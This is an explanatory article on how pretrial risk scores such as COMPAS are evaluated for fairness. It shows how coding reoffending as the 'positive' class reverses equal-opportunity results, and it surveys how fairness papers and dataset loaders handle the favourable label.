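# Mislabelled positive outcomes in fairness benchmarks for pretrial risk assessment

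## Pretrial risk scores and the two meanings of "positive"

Pretrial risk assessment uses records of past cases to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. Many courts in the United States use such estimates, which usually reach the judge as a score. Computer scientists also study pretrial risk in research on algorithmic fairness, which is roughly the question of whether a model treats groups such as Black and white defendants alike. They often test their definitions of fairness on data about who reoffended. One of those definitions, equal opportunity, is met when people who merit a good outcome receive it at the same rate in every group. To compute it, a researcher looks at the people whom the dataset codes as "positive", but in data about reoffending those are usually the people who reoffended.

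### From arrest to release or detention

Procedures after an arrest differ between states. In California, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), an officer takes the arrested person to the county jail for booking, and the sheriff checks whether the person can leave immediately with a citation and a signed promise to appear in court. Those who do not qualify can pay bail at the rate on a county schedule, if they have the money, or wait in custody for a judge. California law generally requires a first hearing, the arraignment, within 48 hours of arrest, excluding Sundays and holidays. In Florida the limit is 24 hours, according to *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), a survey by OPPAGA, the state legislature's research office. In federal court, the hearing takes place on the day the person is arrested and charged or the day after, according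 to the Department of Justice's *Initial Hearing / Arraignment*.

At a California arraignment, the judge can release the defendant on their own recognizance, which is a promise to return to court. Release comes with standard conditions, such as staying in the area and keeping away from victims, and the judge may add GPS monitoring or regular check-ins with an officer. The judge can instead set bail, or order detention if the defendant poses a significant risk to public safety or is unlikely to return. The law presumes the defendant innocent throughout. The word "pretrial" is slightly misleading, since more than 96 percent of California's criminal cases end without a trial.

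"Bail" also has more than one meaning. In ordinary speech it is a sum of money. Lawyers also use it for the process of release, and R Street Institute's *Navigating Bail Reform in America*, a think tank's survey of state laws, reserves "bond" for the mechanism that brings the defendant back to court. Here, bail means the terms on which a court allows pretrial release, which often include money. A Florida defendant can deposit the full amount with the court and recover it, less any unpaid costs, when the case is over. Someone who cannot raise the full amount can pay a bail bond agent a nonrefundable fee, typically 10 percent, to guarantee it. On bail of $20,000, that fee is $2,000. A person who can afford neither often stays in jail until the case ends, despite having been granted bail. A dataset might therefore record either whether a defendant was granted bail or whether the defendant was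 released.

Not every court works this way. Illinois ended cash bail in 2023 (Good Morning America, 2025), and federal law bars a judge from imposing a financial condition that results in detention, according to the Congressional Research Service. But jails still hold many people awaiting trial. In Florida, pretrial detainees made up 68 percent of the jail population in 2024, an average of about 36,000 adults a day, according to OPPAGA.

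After a person is booked, pretrial services staff, who often work for the county probation department, run the person's criminal history through a scoring instrument and put the resulting risk score in a report that the judge reads at or before the arraignment. California's programmes produced 191,381 of these reports in the year to June 2025. In the federal system, U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services* explains that an officer also investigates the defendant's circumstances, combines the score with professional judgement and recommends release or detention. The judge still makes the decision, and the score's influence depends a good deal on the judge. Programme staff in Florida told OPPAGA that some judges rely on screening information more than others, and in 11 counties judges decide without any risk assessment from the local programme.

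No single pretrial risk tool is used in every court in 2026. Of California's 58 trial courts, 37 use or are moving to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), ten use the Ohio Risk Assessment System, ten use a Virginia instrument and San Diego has its own. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, according to *Implementing the PSA*, a list kept by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for new arrest, with higher numbers for higher risk, according to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021). Federal officers use the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which covers missed hearings, new arrests and breaches of release conditions serious enough to risk revocation, according to U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment*. COMPAS, the tool behind most of the fairness literature, became famous through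 data from Florida, but OPPAGA does not name it among the tools in its survey of the state.

### Four groups of defendants

Researchers can check any tool's predictions by choosing a cut-off score, counting everyone who scores at or above it as flagged, and then seeing who reoffends. "Reoffending" here means whatever the dataset records as failure, usually a new arrest, which is not proof of a new crime. Each defendant falls into one of four groups, depending on whether they were flagged and whether they reoffended.

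ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that brought risk scores to wide public attention, includes well-known examples from two of the four groups. Brisha Borden was a false positive because she got a high-risk score but had no new charges when the reporters checked. Vernon Prater was a false negative because he got a low score but later broke into a warehouse and stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. The score was right for the other two groups, which are people it flagged who reoffended and people it didn't flag who did not reoffend.

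| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest** | true negative | false positive (Borden) |
| **New arrest** | false negative (Prater) | true positive |

Statisticians call this a confusion table or confusion matrix. The second word in each name gives the prediction, and the first tells whether the prediction was correct. Most of the rates in the fairness literature are fractions built from these four cells, and two of them matter most here. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the number of people in each cell,

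- true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

The TPR is the share of people in the positive class whom the model predicts to be positive. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2023) uses its other common name, recall. Subtracting it from 1 gives the miss rate, or false negative rate. The FPR is the share of people in the negative class whom the model wrongly predicts to be positive. The TPR and FPR are each calculated along a row of the table, among people with the same actual outcome. A judge knows a person's score but not what the person will do, and so needs a rate calculated down a column, among people with the same prediction.

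### A positive test and a positive outcome

The "positive" in these names has the same meaning as in a medical test. Volusia County, Florida, whose pretrial office tests defendants for drugs, ran 176,442 individual screens in its 2025 fiscal year. Volusia County Pretrial Services' *FY2025 Pretrial Services Annual Report* (2025) lists 5,030 of them as having "positive results", meaning that the laboratory found a drug, not that the result was good.

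A risk tool is built to detect future failure, so by the same convention the people who fail are the positive class, the group that a dataset codes as 1 and whose detection the standard metrics describe. This coding makes sense if the question is how well the tool detects what it was built to detect. The TPR is then the tool's hit rate, and a tool with a low TPR is missing people like Prater.

In everyday English a positive outcome is a good one, which for a defendant would be a low-risk rating or release. "Favourable outcome" is a safer term for the prediction or decision that benefits the person judged. In a hiring dataset, where 1 might stand for a job offer, the positive class is also the favourable outcome, so someone who learned the fairness metrics on such data would have had no reason to distinguish the two. In pretrial risk assessment they are opposites. The positive class contains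 the people who reoffended, and a positive prediction is unfavourable to the defendant.

The arithmetic also works if the data are coded the other way. Official descriptions of pretrial work already use both framings. U.S. Courts presents the PTRA as a measure of the risk of missed appearances, rearrest and violations, then says the officer's report to the judge addresses the defendant's "likelihood of success if released". A programmer thinking of the second phrase might well code success as 1. Each defendant's score, record and cell in the table would stay the same, but the names of the cells would change. Borden, who succeeded although the tool predicted failure, would become a false negative, and Prater would become a false positive.

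Nor can one tell from the table alone whether a flag does a person harm. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, a philosopher's argument about false positive rates, gives a neat example. Suppose officials used COMPAS to hand out cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest, and to nobody else. The scores and the counts could be exactly what they are now, yet a flag would be the favourable outcome and a false positive would be a person who received money by mistake. What makes a flag unfavourable before trial is the use that courts make of it, namely as a reason to detain someone or to attach heavier conditions. (It is only a reason. A judge can release a flagged defendant and detain an unflagged one, so "flagged" should not be read as "jailed".)

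### COMPAS and the Broward County counts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. It draws on a questionnaire that people answer when they are booked into jail, and it does not take race as an input. Each pretrial defendant in Broward County received at least three scores from 1 to 10, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial.

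In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared those scores with what happened afterwards, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 who were assessed pretrial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records running to April 2016. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75 percent of the matches. For most of the analysis, recidivism meant a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for failing to appear in court. A defendant who skipped a hearing and did nothing else therefore counts as a success, even though missed hearings are one of the two things a pretrial judge worries about.

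ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that supervision agencies are more interested in them than in low scores. After excluding people with less than two years of follow-up, the reporters had 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. The counts for these two groups follow, with the share of each row that the score flagged.

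| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 | 44.8% |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 | 72.0% |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 | 23.5% |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 | 52.3% |

With reoffending as the positive class, the last column gives the false positive rate in the "no new arrest" rows and the true positive rate in the "new arrest" rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, like Borden, COMPAS flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants, a false positive rate of 44.8 percent, and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23.5 percent. (Long, like many others, prints the first figure as 44.9 percent. ProPublica gives 44.85, which rounds up to 44.9, but the division gives 44.847.) COMPAS missed white defendants more often. Among defendants who had a new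 arrest, like Prater, it failed to flag 461 of 966 white defendants, or 47.7 percent, and 532 of 1,901 Black defendants, or 28.0 percent.

The gap in false positive rates remains when medium scores don't count as flags. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 and above, the rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms.

In the "flagged" column, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants had a new arrest, so a COMPAS flag meant much the same thing in both groups. This similarity and the unequal error rates come from the same eight numbers. Both can occur because new arrests were more common among the Black defendants in the data, at 51 percent against 39 percent. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that the newsroom's statistics ignored this difference, and whether unequal error rates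 show unfairness is still disputed. The data also have faults, including a processing error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified in the two-year files. They have nonetheless become a standard testing ground for definitions of fairness, including equal opportunity.

Testing equal opportunity on these counts requires first choosing which outcome is "positive". On the detection coding, the true positives are the 1,369 Black and 505 white defendants whom COMPAS flagged and who then had a new arrest. If "positive" means the good outcome, the true positives are the 990 Black and 1,139 white defendants who got a low score and had no new arrest. Software will report a true positive rate under either definition.

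## What equal opportunity requires and what a swapped label does to it

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with the good outcome in mind. They wrote that in a problem with only two outcomes, "we often think of the outcome Y = 1 as the 'advantaged' outcome", and gave as examples not defaulting on a loan, admission to a college and receiving a promotion. The formula can be computed just as easily when Y = 1 is the bad outcome.

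### The definition and its loan example

In the formula, Y is the true outcome, coded 0 or 1, Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction of it, and A is the group a person belongs to. Hardt and colleagues start from a stricter condition, equalized odds, under which the prediction may depend on the group only through the true outcome. With two outcomes and two groups, this comes to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps the requirement on true positive rates and drops the other:

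Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

In words, among people whose outcome was 1, the model predicts 1 equally often in both groups.

Their example is a lender. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the definition doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay, and the lender approves 80 in one group and 60 in the other. The lender fails the test by 20 percentage points, however many future defaulters it also approves.

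Hardt and colleagues then tried the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian non-defaulters. To meet equal opportunity, the researchers gave each racial group its own cut-off, chosen so that the same fraction of non-defaulters qualified in every group. A lender using those cut-offs would earn 92.8 percent of the maximum profit. Under equalized odds, which also requires the same fraction of defaulters to qualify in every group, it would earn 80.2 percent.

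The formula contains a group, an outcome and a prediction, but no term for how much the prediction benefits or harms the person who receives it. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of those three variables. Their paper does use a loss function, which assigns a loss to each kind of error, but uses it to choose the best predictor among those that already meet the criterion, and in the credit study the losses are the lender's. The moral content of equal opportunity therefore depends on the remark about the "advantaged" outcome. Without that remark, the definition requires only that a model detect some class equally well in both groups, and the class could be good borrowers, tumours or reoffenders.

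That remark is easy to miss. Earlier in the paper, where the notation first appears, the example of Y is "default on loan". In the credit study, the authors again call their target "any-account default", although their Y = 1 class contains the people who did not default. A reader who follows the prose will apply the criterion correctly, but a programmer who codes default as 1 and copies the formula will measure how reliably the lender spots defaulters.

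Summaries shorten the definition of equal opportunity further. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, write that the metric rules out discrimination among people "assigned the positive classification", and add that in lending the positive class is repayment. The lending example makes the meaning clear, but the definition itself no longer mentions advantage. Researchers then apply it to different datasets. In a typical case, a single table in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) uses Y = 1 for good outcomes in two datasets (creditworthiness in a German credit dataset and income above $50,000 in a census dataset) and for a bad one, rearrest within two years, in ProPublica's.

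In a footnote to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) write that equality of opportunity concerns the more desirable outcome class. If the classes are recidivism and no recidivism, they explain, it applies to the people who did not recidivate, even though the paper labels recidivism "positive" throughout. They admit that desirability can be unclear in other data, such as when a model predicts whether an arrest will be for burglary or for buying a gun on someone else's behalf. When the classes are "new arrest" and "no new arrest", the second is clearly more desirable.

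### Exchanging 0 and 1

Take data in which 1 means a new arrest and a flag counts as a prediction of 1. Now exchange 0 and 1 in both columns, so that the recoded outcome is Y′ = 1 − Y and the recoded prediction is Ŷ′ = 1 − Ŷ. Within any group,

Pr(Ŷ′ = 1 | Y′ = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0) = TNR = 1 − FPR

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of people in the negative class whom the model predicts to be negative. The true positive rate of the recoded data is thus the true negative rate of the original data. And because the TNR and the FPR always add up to 1, two groups with equal true negative rates must have equal false positive rates as well. Demanding equal true positive rates after the recoding is the same as demanding equal false positive rates before it.

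Equality of false positive rates is called predictive equality. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) define it for the pretrial setting: among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain the same proportion in each racial group. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) defines equality of opportunity as equal true positive rates (or, equivalently, equal miss rates) and predictive equality as equal true negative rates (or equal false positive rates).

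The literature has two names for one condition, and the right name depends on how the outcome is coded. On data where 1 means a new arrest, the condition that protects people who are not arrested again is called "predictive equality", while "equal opportunity", computed literally, concerns people who were arrested again. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, use neither name, but suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial risk and equal false negative rates for loans, where the "deserving" people are the positive class.

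Even a label described as a "benefit" may not be the favourable outcome for the defendant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues set y = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and describe y as the benefit of detaining that person, meaning the benefit to public safety. Someone who skimmed the paper for the beneficial value would pick y = 1, the class a defendant has least reason to want.

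The swap affects other measures in different ways. In the table below, the selection rate is the share of a group that the model predicts as positive, and F1 is a common summary of how well a model detects the positive class.

| Measure | Quantity on the original coding | After exchanging 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | becomes predictive equality |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive predictions that prove correct | TN / (TN + FN), the share of negative predictions that prove correct |
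| Selection-rate ratio | one group's selection rate divided by the other's | a new ratio, and not simply 1 divided by the old one |
| Statistical parity difference | one group's selection rate minus the other's | same size, opposite sign |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR, both equal across groups | same requirement |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | same value |

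Swapping the labels doesn't change whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds, because equalized odds constrains both classes. The swap turns the TPR into the TNR and the FPR into the miss rate, and if the old pair was equal across groups, so is the new one. A researcher unsure of the coding could therefore test equalized odds and get the same pass or fail either way. Equal opportunity constrains only one class, which is why it cost less to satisfy in the credit study, and the swap changes which class that is.

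Equal opportunity and predictive equality also respond to class imbalance in opposite ways, according to Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*. They generated all 553,270,671 ways of distributing 56 people among the eight cells of a two-group table. A gap of exactly zero was more common for equal opportunity when the positive class was small, and for predictive equality when the negative class was small. If only a few defendants in a court fail, a researcher who treats failure as the favourable outcome tests equal opportunity on only those few people, and is more likely to find perfect fairness by chance.

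F1 depends on which class is coded as positive because its formula leaves out the true negatives. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, list this among its defects and recommend the Matthews correlation, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and does not change when the positive and negative classes are swapped.

Accuracy does not depend on which outcome is labelled positive, so a routine accuracy check will not catch a swap made in both the outcomes and the predictions. If a programmer recodes both, COMPAS's accuracy over all 7,214 defendants stays at 65.4 percent and nothing looks wrong. If the programmer recodes the outcomes but forgets the predictions, accuracy falls to 34.6 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin, and most people would look for the bug.

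### The COMPAS counts under both codings

Researchers usually report equal opportunity as the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the advantaged group's. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives the current form of this formula and states that it is meaningful only if 1 is the favourable outcome. A negative result then means that deserving people in the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision less often than their counterparts in the advantaged group. In what follows, Black defendants are the disadvantaged group.

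Take a low-risk rating as favourable. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 990 got a low score, or 55.2 percent. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, 1,139 did, or 76.5 percent. The equal opportunity difference is −21.4 points. (Subtracting the rounded rates gives −21.3. The differences here all come from unrounded figures.)

If software expects the good outcome where the data record a new arrest, it treats a high-risk rating as favourable. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS flagged 72.0 percent of Black defendants and 52.3 percent of white defendants as high-risk, a difference of +19.7 points. By the usual rule, this difference means that COMPAS favours Black defendants, even though the supposed advantage is being rated high-risk more often.

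The other measures can be worked out from the same eight counts.

| Black compared with white defendants | Low-risk rating as favourable | High-risk rating as favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 55.2% − 76.5% = −21.4 points | 72.0% − 52.3% = +19.7 points |
| Statistical parity difference | 41.2% − 65.2% = −24.0 points | 58.8% − 34.8% = +24.0 points |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.63 | 1.69 |
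| Predictive parity difference | 65.0% − 71.2% = −6.1 points | 63.0% − 59.1% = +3.8 points |
| F1 | 0.60 against 0.74 | 0.67 against 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% against 67.0% | 63.8% against 67.0% |

Every row but the last changes direction. Someone who computed the whole right-hand column as a cross-check might be reassured to find four measures agreeing with the mistaken equal opportunity figure, but this agreement is very weak evidence that the figure is correct, because all of the measures use the same coding.

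The selection-rate ratio matters because many auditors compare it with the four-fifths rule, a legal benchmark from American hiring guidelines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if a race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, and smaller differences may also count. The regulation does not govern risk scores, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to treating a rule of thumb for employers as the law of disparate impact in general. Fairness software and papers still widely use the rule as a benchmark.

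With a low-risk rating as the selected outcome, the ratio is 41.2 divided by 65.2, or 0.63, and COMPAS fails. With a high-risk rating instead, the ratio is 1.69, which passes a check that flags only values below 0.80. But the regulation puts the group with the highest rate in the denominator, which makes the ratio 34.8 divided by 58.8, or 0.59. COMPAS would then fail for disadvantaging white defendants, because it rates too few of them high risk.

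### When the verdict reverses

Swapping the favourable label reverses the equal opportunity verdict exactly when the model flags the same group more often both among people who reoffend and among people who do not. Let g₁ be the disadvantaged group's flag rate minus the advantaged group's among people who reoffend, and let g₀ be the same difference among people who do not. If a low-risk rating is favourable, the equal opportunity difference is −g₀, because people who are not flagged are rated low-risk. If a high-risk rating is favourable, the difference is g₁. These two values have opposite signs exactly when g₀ and g₁ have the same sign.

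COMPAS fits the pattern, with g₁ at +19.7 points and g₀ at +21.4. If one group's scores run higher in both classes, any single cut-off applied to both groups will produce gaps in the same direction. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) also describes the tilt in the Broward scores, calling COMPAS "harsher" towards Black defendants relative to how often they reoffended. COMPAS flagged 58.8 percent of Black defendants although 51.4 percent reoffended, and flagged 34.8 percent of white defendants although 39.3 percent reoffended.

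The verdict can stay the same when the label is swapped. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who reoffend and 100 who do not, and a score works less well for A.

| | Flagged among 100 who reoffend | Flagged among 100 who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 |

When a low-risk rating is coded as favourable, A's true positive rate is 60 percent and B's is 80, a difference of −20 points. When a high-risk rating is coded as favourable, the rates and the difference are the same. A appears worse off under both codings, so a researcher with swapped labels would publish the right number for the wrong reason. The correct −20 means that people in A who don't reoffend get low-risk ratings less often than their counterparts in B, whereas the swapped −20 means that people in A who do reoffend are flagged as high-risk less often, which benefits them. Some scores do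 predict less well for one group. In the credit study, Hardt and colleagues found that the scores classified white borrowers more accurately than borrowers from minority groups.

In an intermediate case, one coding shows a gap and the other shows none. Berk and colleagues give an example, intended to illustrate trade-offs, with 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole and an algorithm tuned separately for the men. Among people who succeed on parole, the algorithm correctly predicts success for 300 of 500 women and 300 of 500 men. Both rates are 60 percent, so equal opportunity holds. Among people who fail, it correctly predicts failure for 300 of 500 women (60 percent) and 800 of 1,000 men (80 percent). With swapped labels, the equal opportunity measure would therefore show a 20-point advantage for men when the correct gap is zero. Berk and colleagues remark that by this measure the algorithm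 "performs better for men", which is fair as a comment on detection, but the better performance is only in predicting failure.

### A different claim about different people

Reversing the sign of a swapped equal opportunity result doesn't correct it. That works for statistical parity, because its two versions count the same defendants. For equal opportunity, reversing the sign of +19.7 gives −19.7, but the correct figure is −21.4. These figures are close only because the two gaps in flag rates happen to be similar in Broward County. In Berk and colleagues' parole example, reversing the sign would give a gap of 20 points when the true gap is zero.

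The correct difference covers the 3,283 Black and white defendants with no new arrest, and the swapped one covers the 2,867 who had one, so no defendant counts toward both. Equal opportunity exists to protect people like Brisha Borden, whom COMPAS flagged but who had no new charges, and the swapped calculation leaves them out.

The data-processing error in ProPublica's files gives a practical demonstration. Barenstein's correction removes 557 Black and 322 white defendants, all of them from the rows for people with a new arrest. The swapped difference moves from +19.7 to +20.9 points. The correct one stays at −21.4, to the last decimal, because the correction does not touch a single person it describes. (The selection-rate ratios, which use everyone, shift slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64 and from 1.69 to 1.77.)

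Researchers can correctly treat a prediction of reoffending as a harm and still protect the wrong people from it. In one experiment, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) trained a small neural network on the COMPAS data with reoffending as the positive label, under a constraint it called equal opportunity. The stated aim was that "no group is unfairly getting targeted". The constraint capped how often the network could predict reoffending in any group, which makes sense only if that prediction is bad to receive. But the cap applied only to people whose label was 1, the ones who did reoffend. It did not limit how often the network flagged people who did not reoffend, and they have the better claim to have been unfairly targeted.

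How much equal treatment of people who reoffend matters, and to whom, is a separate moral question. COMPAS does flag people who reoffend at different rates by race, and a researcher can reasonably report that gap as a difference in detection or leniency. It is wrong to call it a difference in opportunity that favors Black defendants, because equal opportunity here concerns people who do not reoffend, and the benefit is avoiding a flag.

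The sign of a reported difference can help a reader spot the mistake. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced a widely used fairness toolkit, interprets a statistical parity difference below zero as "higher benefit for the privileged group", and names "Did not recidivate" as the favourable label for COMPAS. Under that convention, a positive value on the COMPAS data should look strange to anyone who remembers ProPublica's findings. Many papers omit the sign, however. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, generally reports the absolute difference between the two sides of each fairness definition. That is sensible for ranking methods by how close they come to equality. But on the Broward counts, taking absolute values turns −21.4 and +19.7 percentage points into 0.21 and 0.20, which would look like the same finding in neighbouring rows of a results table.

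## How software and papers come to treat reoffending as the favourable outcome

A researcher who measures equal opportunity on the COMPAS data usually uses ProPublica's file of defendants, a library someone else wrote to load it, and a fairness formula from a third source. Each can be correct by itself, and the mistake happens when the researcher combines them without checking what a label of 1 means.

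### From a data column to a fairness score

ProPublica's file has a column named `two_year_recid`, which holds 1 for a defendant who had a new arrest within two years and 0 for one who did not. Most people who load the file want to predict that column, so they make it the outcome Y. Standard software then computes the true positive rate for the class coded 1, and a fairness function computes this rate for each group and subtracts. The result is a valid measure of the difference in how well the model detects reoffending. The researcher goes wrong by reporting it as a difference in opportunity, following a definition written with lending or hiring in mind.

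Software papers often define the favourable label by example. *FairMask* (2021), which proposes a way of making models fairer, defines it as the label that grants a person a privilege "such as a job offer". In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020), Jones, Hickey and colleagues at Experian, the credit bureau, compare 28 ways of building a model. They treat a prediction of 1 as the favourable outcome, and their examples include approved applications for loans, bail and parole.

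This is the right convention for equal opportunity, and the bail example shows that Jones and colleagues had considered defendants. But `two_year_recid` does not record whether a court approved bail. A researcher who applies the convention to ProPublica's file has to recode the column first, and the formula will still run if they forget. Jones and colleagues did not face this problem because their real datasets cover Titanic survival, income, and German credit.

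Their formulas would also make the mistake hard to see, because they discard the direction of a difference. The equal opportunity score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates, and the selection-rate ratio is always the smaller rate divided by the larger. On the Broward County counts, the equal opportunity score is 0.79 with the correct coding and 0.80 with the swapped one, and the ratio fails the four-fifths rule with both. Someone with swapped labels would correctly conclude that COMPAS treats the groups unequally, and would have no reason to check the labels.

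Researchers can easily lose track of what 1 means, even in a dataset they have just used. Jones and colleagues describe the target in the German credit data as an indicator of future default, yet they list its average value as 0.70. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 2.33 good borrowers for every bad one, which makes 70 percent of them good, so 1 must stand for good credit. The numbers in Jones and colleagues' paper follow its convention, and only the description of the target is backwards.

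*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, found that the documentation for the popular release of the German loan data reverses the column for foreign workers. If that documentation were correct, fewer than 5 percent of the people who got loans from a bank in southern Germany would have been German. According to the survey, this error doesn't affect numerical results, although it could mislead anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour. A reversed outcome column is worse, because measures of equal opportunity depend on which outcome the researcher codes as 1.

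### What dataset loaders return

A dataset loader is a short program that reads a file and returns the inputs, the outcome and usually the groups to compare. AIF360, the toolkit introduced in *AI Fairness 360*, has a COMPAS loader whose default settings guard against treating reoffending as the favourable outcome. They name `two_year_recid` as the label and separately set `favorable_classes=[0]`. According to the documentation, 0 is favourable because it means no recidivism. The loader also attaches a dictionary to the data that maps 1 to "Did recid." and 0 to "No recid."

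The loader keeps ProPublica's coding and separately records that 0 is the favourable label. With the default settings, the toolkit's parity measures therefore correctly count predictions of 0 when they compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome.

This protection can fail if the user changes the setting or uses software that doesn't read it. For example, AIF360 lets users convert a dataset into an ordinary table. If a researcher then passes the label column to another package, that package receives only a list of zeros and ones, in which 1 still means a new arrest.

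Other libraries return the recidivism column and leave users to interpret it. In Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.datasets._load_dataset*, the COMPAS function returns `two_year_recid` unchanged and has no setting for the favourable class. The same file prepares well over a dozen datasets, and the meaning of a label of 1 varies among them.

| Dataset in Holistic AI's library | What 1 means | Favourable to the person? |
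|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | income above $50,000 | yes |
| Law school | passed the bar exam | yes |
| German credit | bad credit risk | no |
| Diabetes | readmitted to hospital within 30 days | no |
| Clinical records | died | no |
| COMPAS | new arrest within two years | no |

Researchers often test a new method by running the same code on several datasets. If they reported the gap in true positive rates for each dataset here, it would measure something like a difference in opportunity for the census and the bar exam, but a difference in how well the model detects bad outcomes for the other four. An average over all six would be very hard to interpret.

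The order of the groups varies too. For comparisons by sex, Holistic AI's library labels men as group "a" in the census and COMPAS data but women as group "a" in the law school data. The sign of a difference can therefore reverse even if the outcome coding is right. AIF360 treats women as the privileged sex in the COMPAS data, and its documentation shows how to make men the privileged group instead.

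skfair, a Python package, also loads COMPAS with `two_year_recid` as the default target. Its documentation lists settings for the file's format and for preprocessing, but none for a favourable class, and it does not explain what 0 and 1 stand for. For the programming language R, mlr3fairness' *COMPAS Dataset* describes the column as showing whether a defendant "is rearrested" within two years, which is clearer, but it names neither a positive nor a favourable class. (The same page advises against benchmarking on COMPAS at all.)

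None of these loaders has a bug. Someone building a detector needs the raw column, and a library's developers can't know what users will do with the predictions. But of the four, only AIF360 specifies which outcome is favourable, as a default that the user can see and question.

When a data loader does not document which outcome is favourable, a researcher can make this clear with one sentence in the paper. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) took its COMPAS data from a preprocessed file in the code repository of an earlier comparison of fairness methods. The text states that Y = 1 denotes a recidivist, and that the decision variable D is 1 for detention and 0 for release. Readers can tell from these definitions which predictions are bad for the defendant, even if the file does not make this clear.

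### What papers on COMPAS actually compare

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found COMPAS in 81 of the 558 articles it surveyed, more than any other dataset except the Adult census data. The survey remarks that algorithms with equal true positive rates on COMPAS "are deemed fair under the equal opportunity measure", without mentioning which class is positive. If reoffending is the positive class, equal true positive rates mean that an algorithm detects the same share of reoffenders in each group. The survey's point in that passage, that arrests are a poor record of crime, holds whichever class is positive.

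The clearest case of a swapped label is in *Software Engineering for Fairness* (Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which tunes the settings of standard models to make them fairer. The paper defines a favourable label as one that "gives an advantage to the receiver", such as being hired or receiving a loan. Its table of datasets lists high income as favourable for the census data, good credit for the German data, and "Did recid" (did reoffend) for COMPAS.

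The entry contradicts the paper's own definition. It also fits badly with the rest of its row, which names white defendants as the privileged group. In ProPublica's counts, new arrests were more common among Black defendants, so if a new arrest were the favourable outcome, white defendants would be the disadvantaged group.

The authors could have made a slip in the table and still computed the metric correctly. Their results suggest otherwise, though the reasoning takes a few steps. Models that researchers train on COMPAS tend to show a larger racial gap among people who reoffend than among people who do not. In the model of Zafar and colleagues the gaps are 30 and 18 points, and in the one that Le Quy and colleagues trained they are 39 and 25. (COMPAS's own scores do not show this pattern, since their gaps are nearly equal.)

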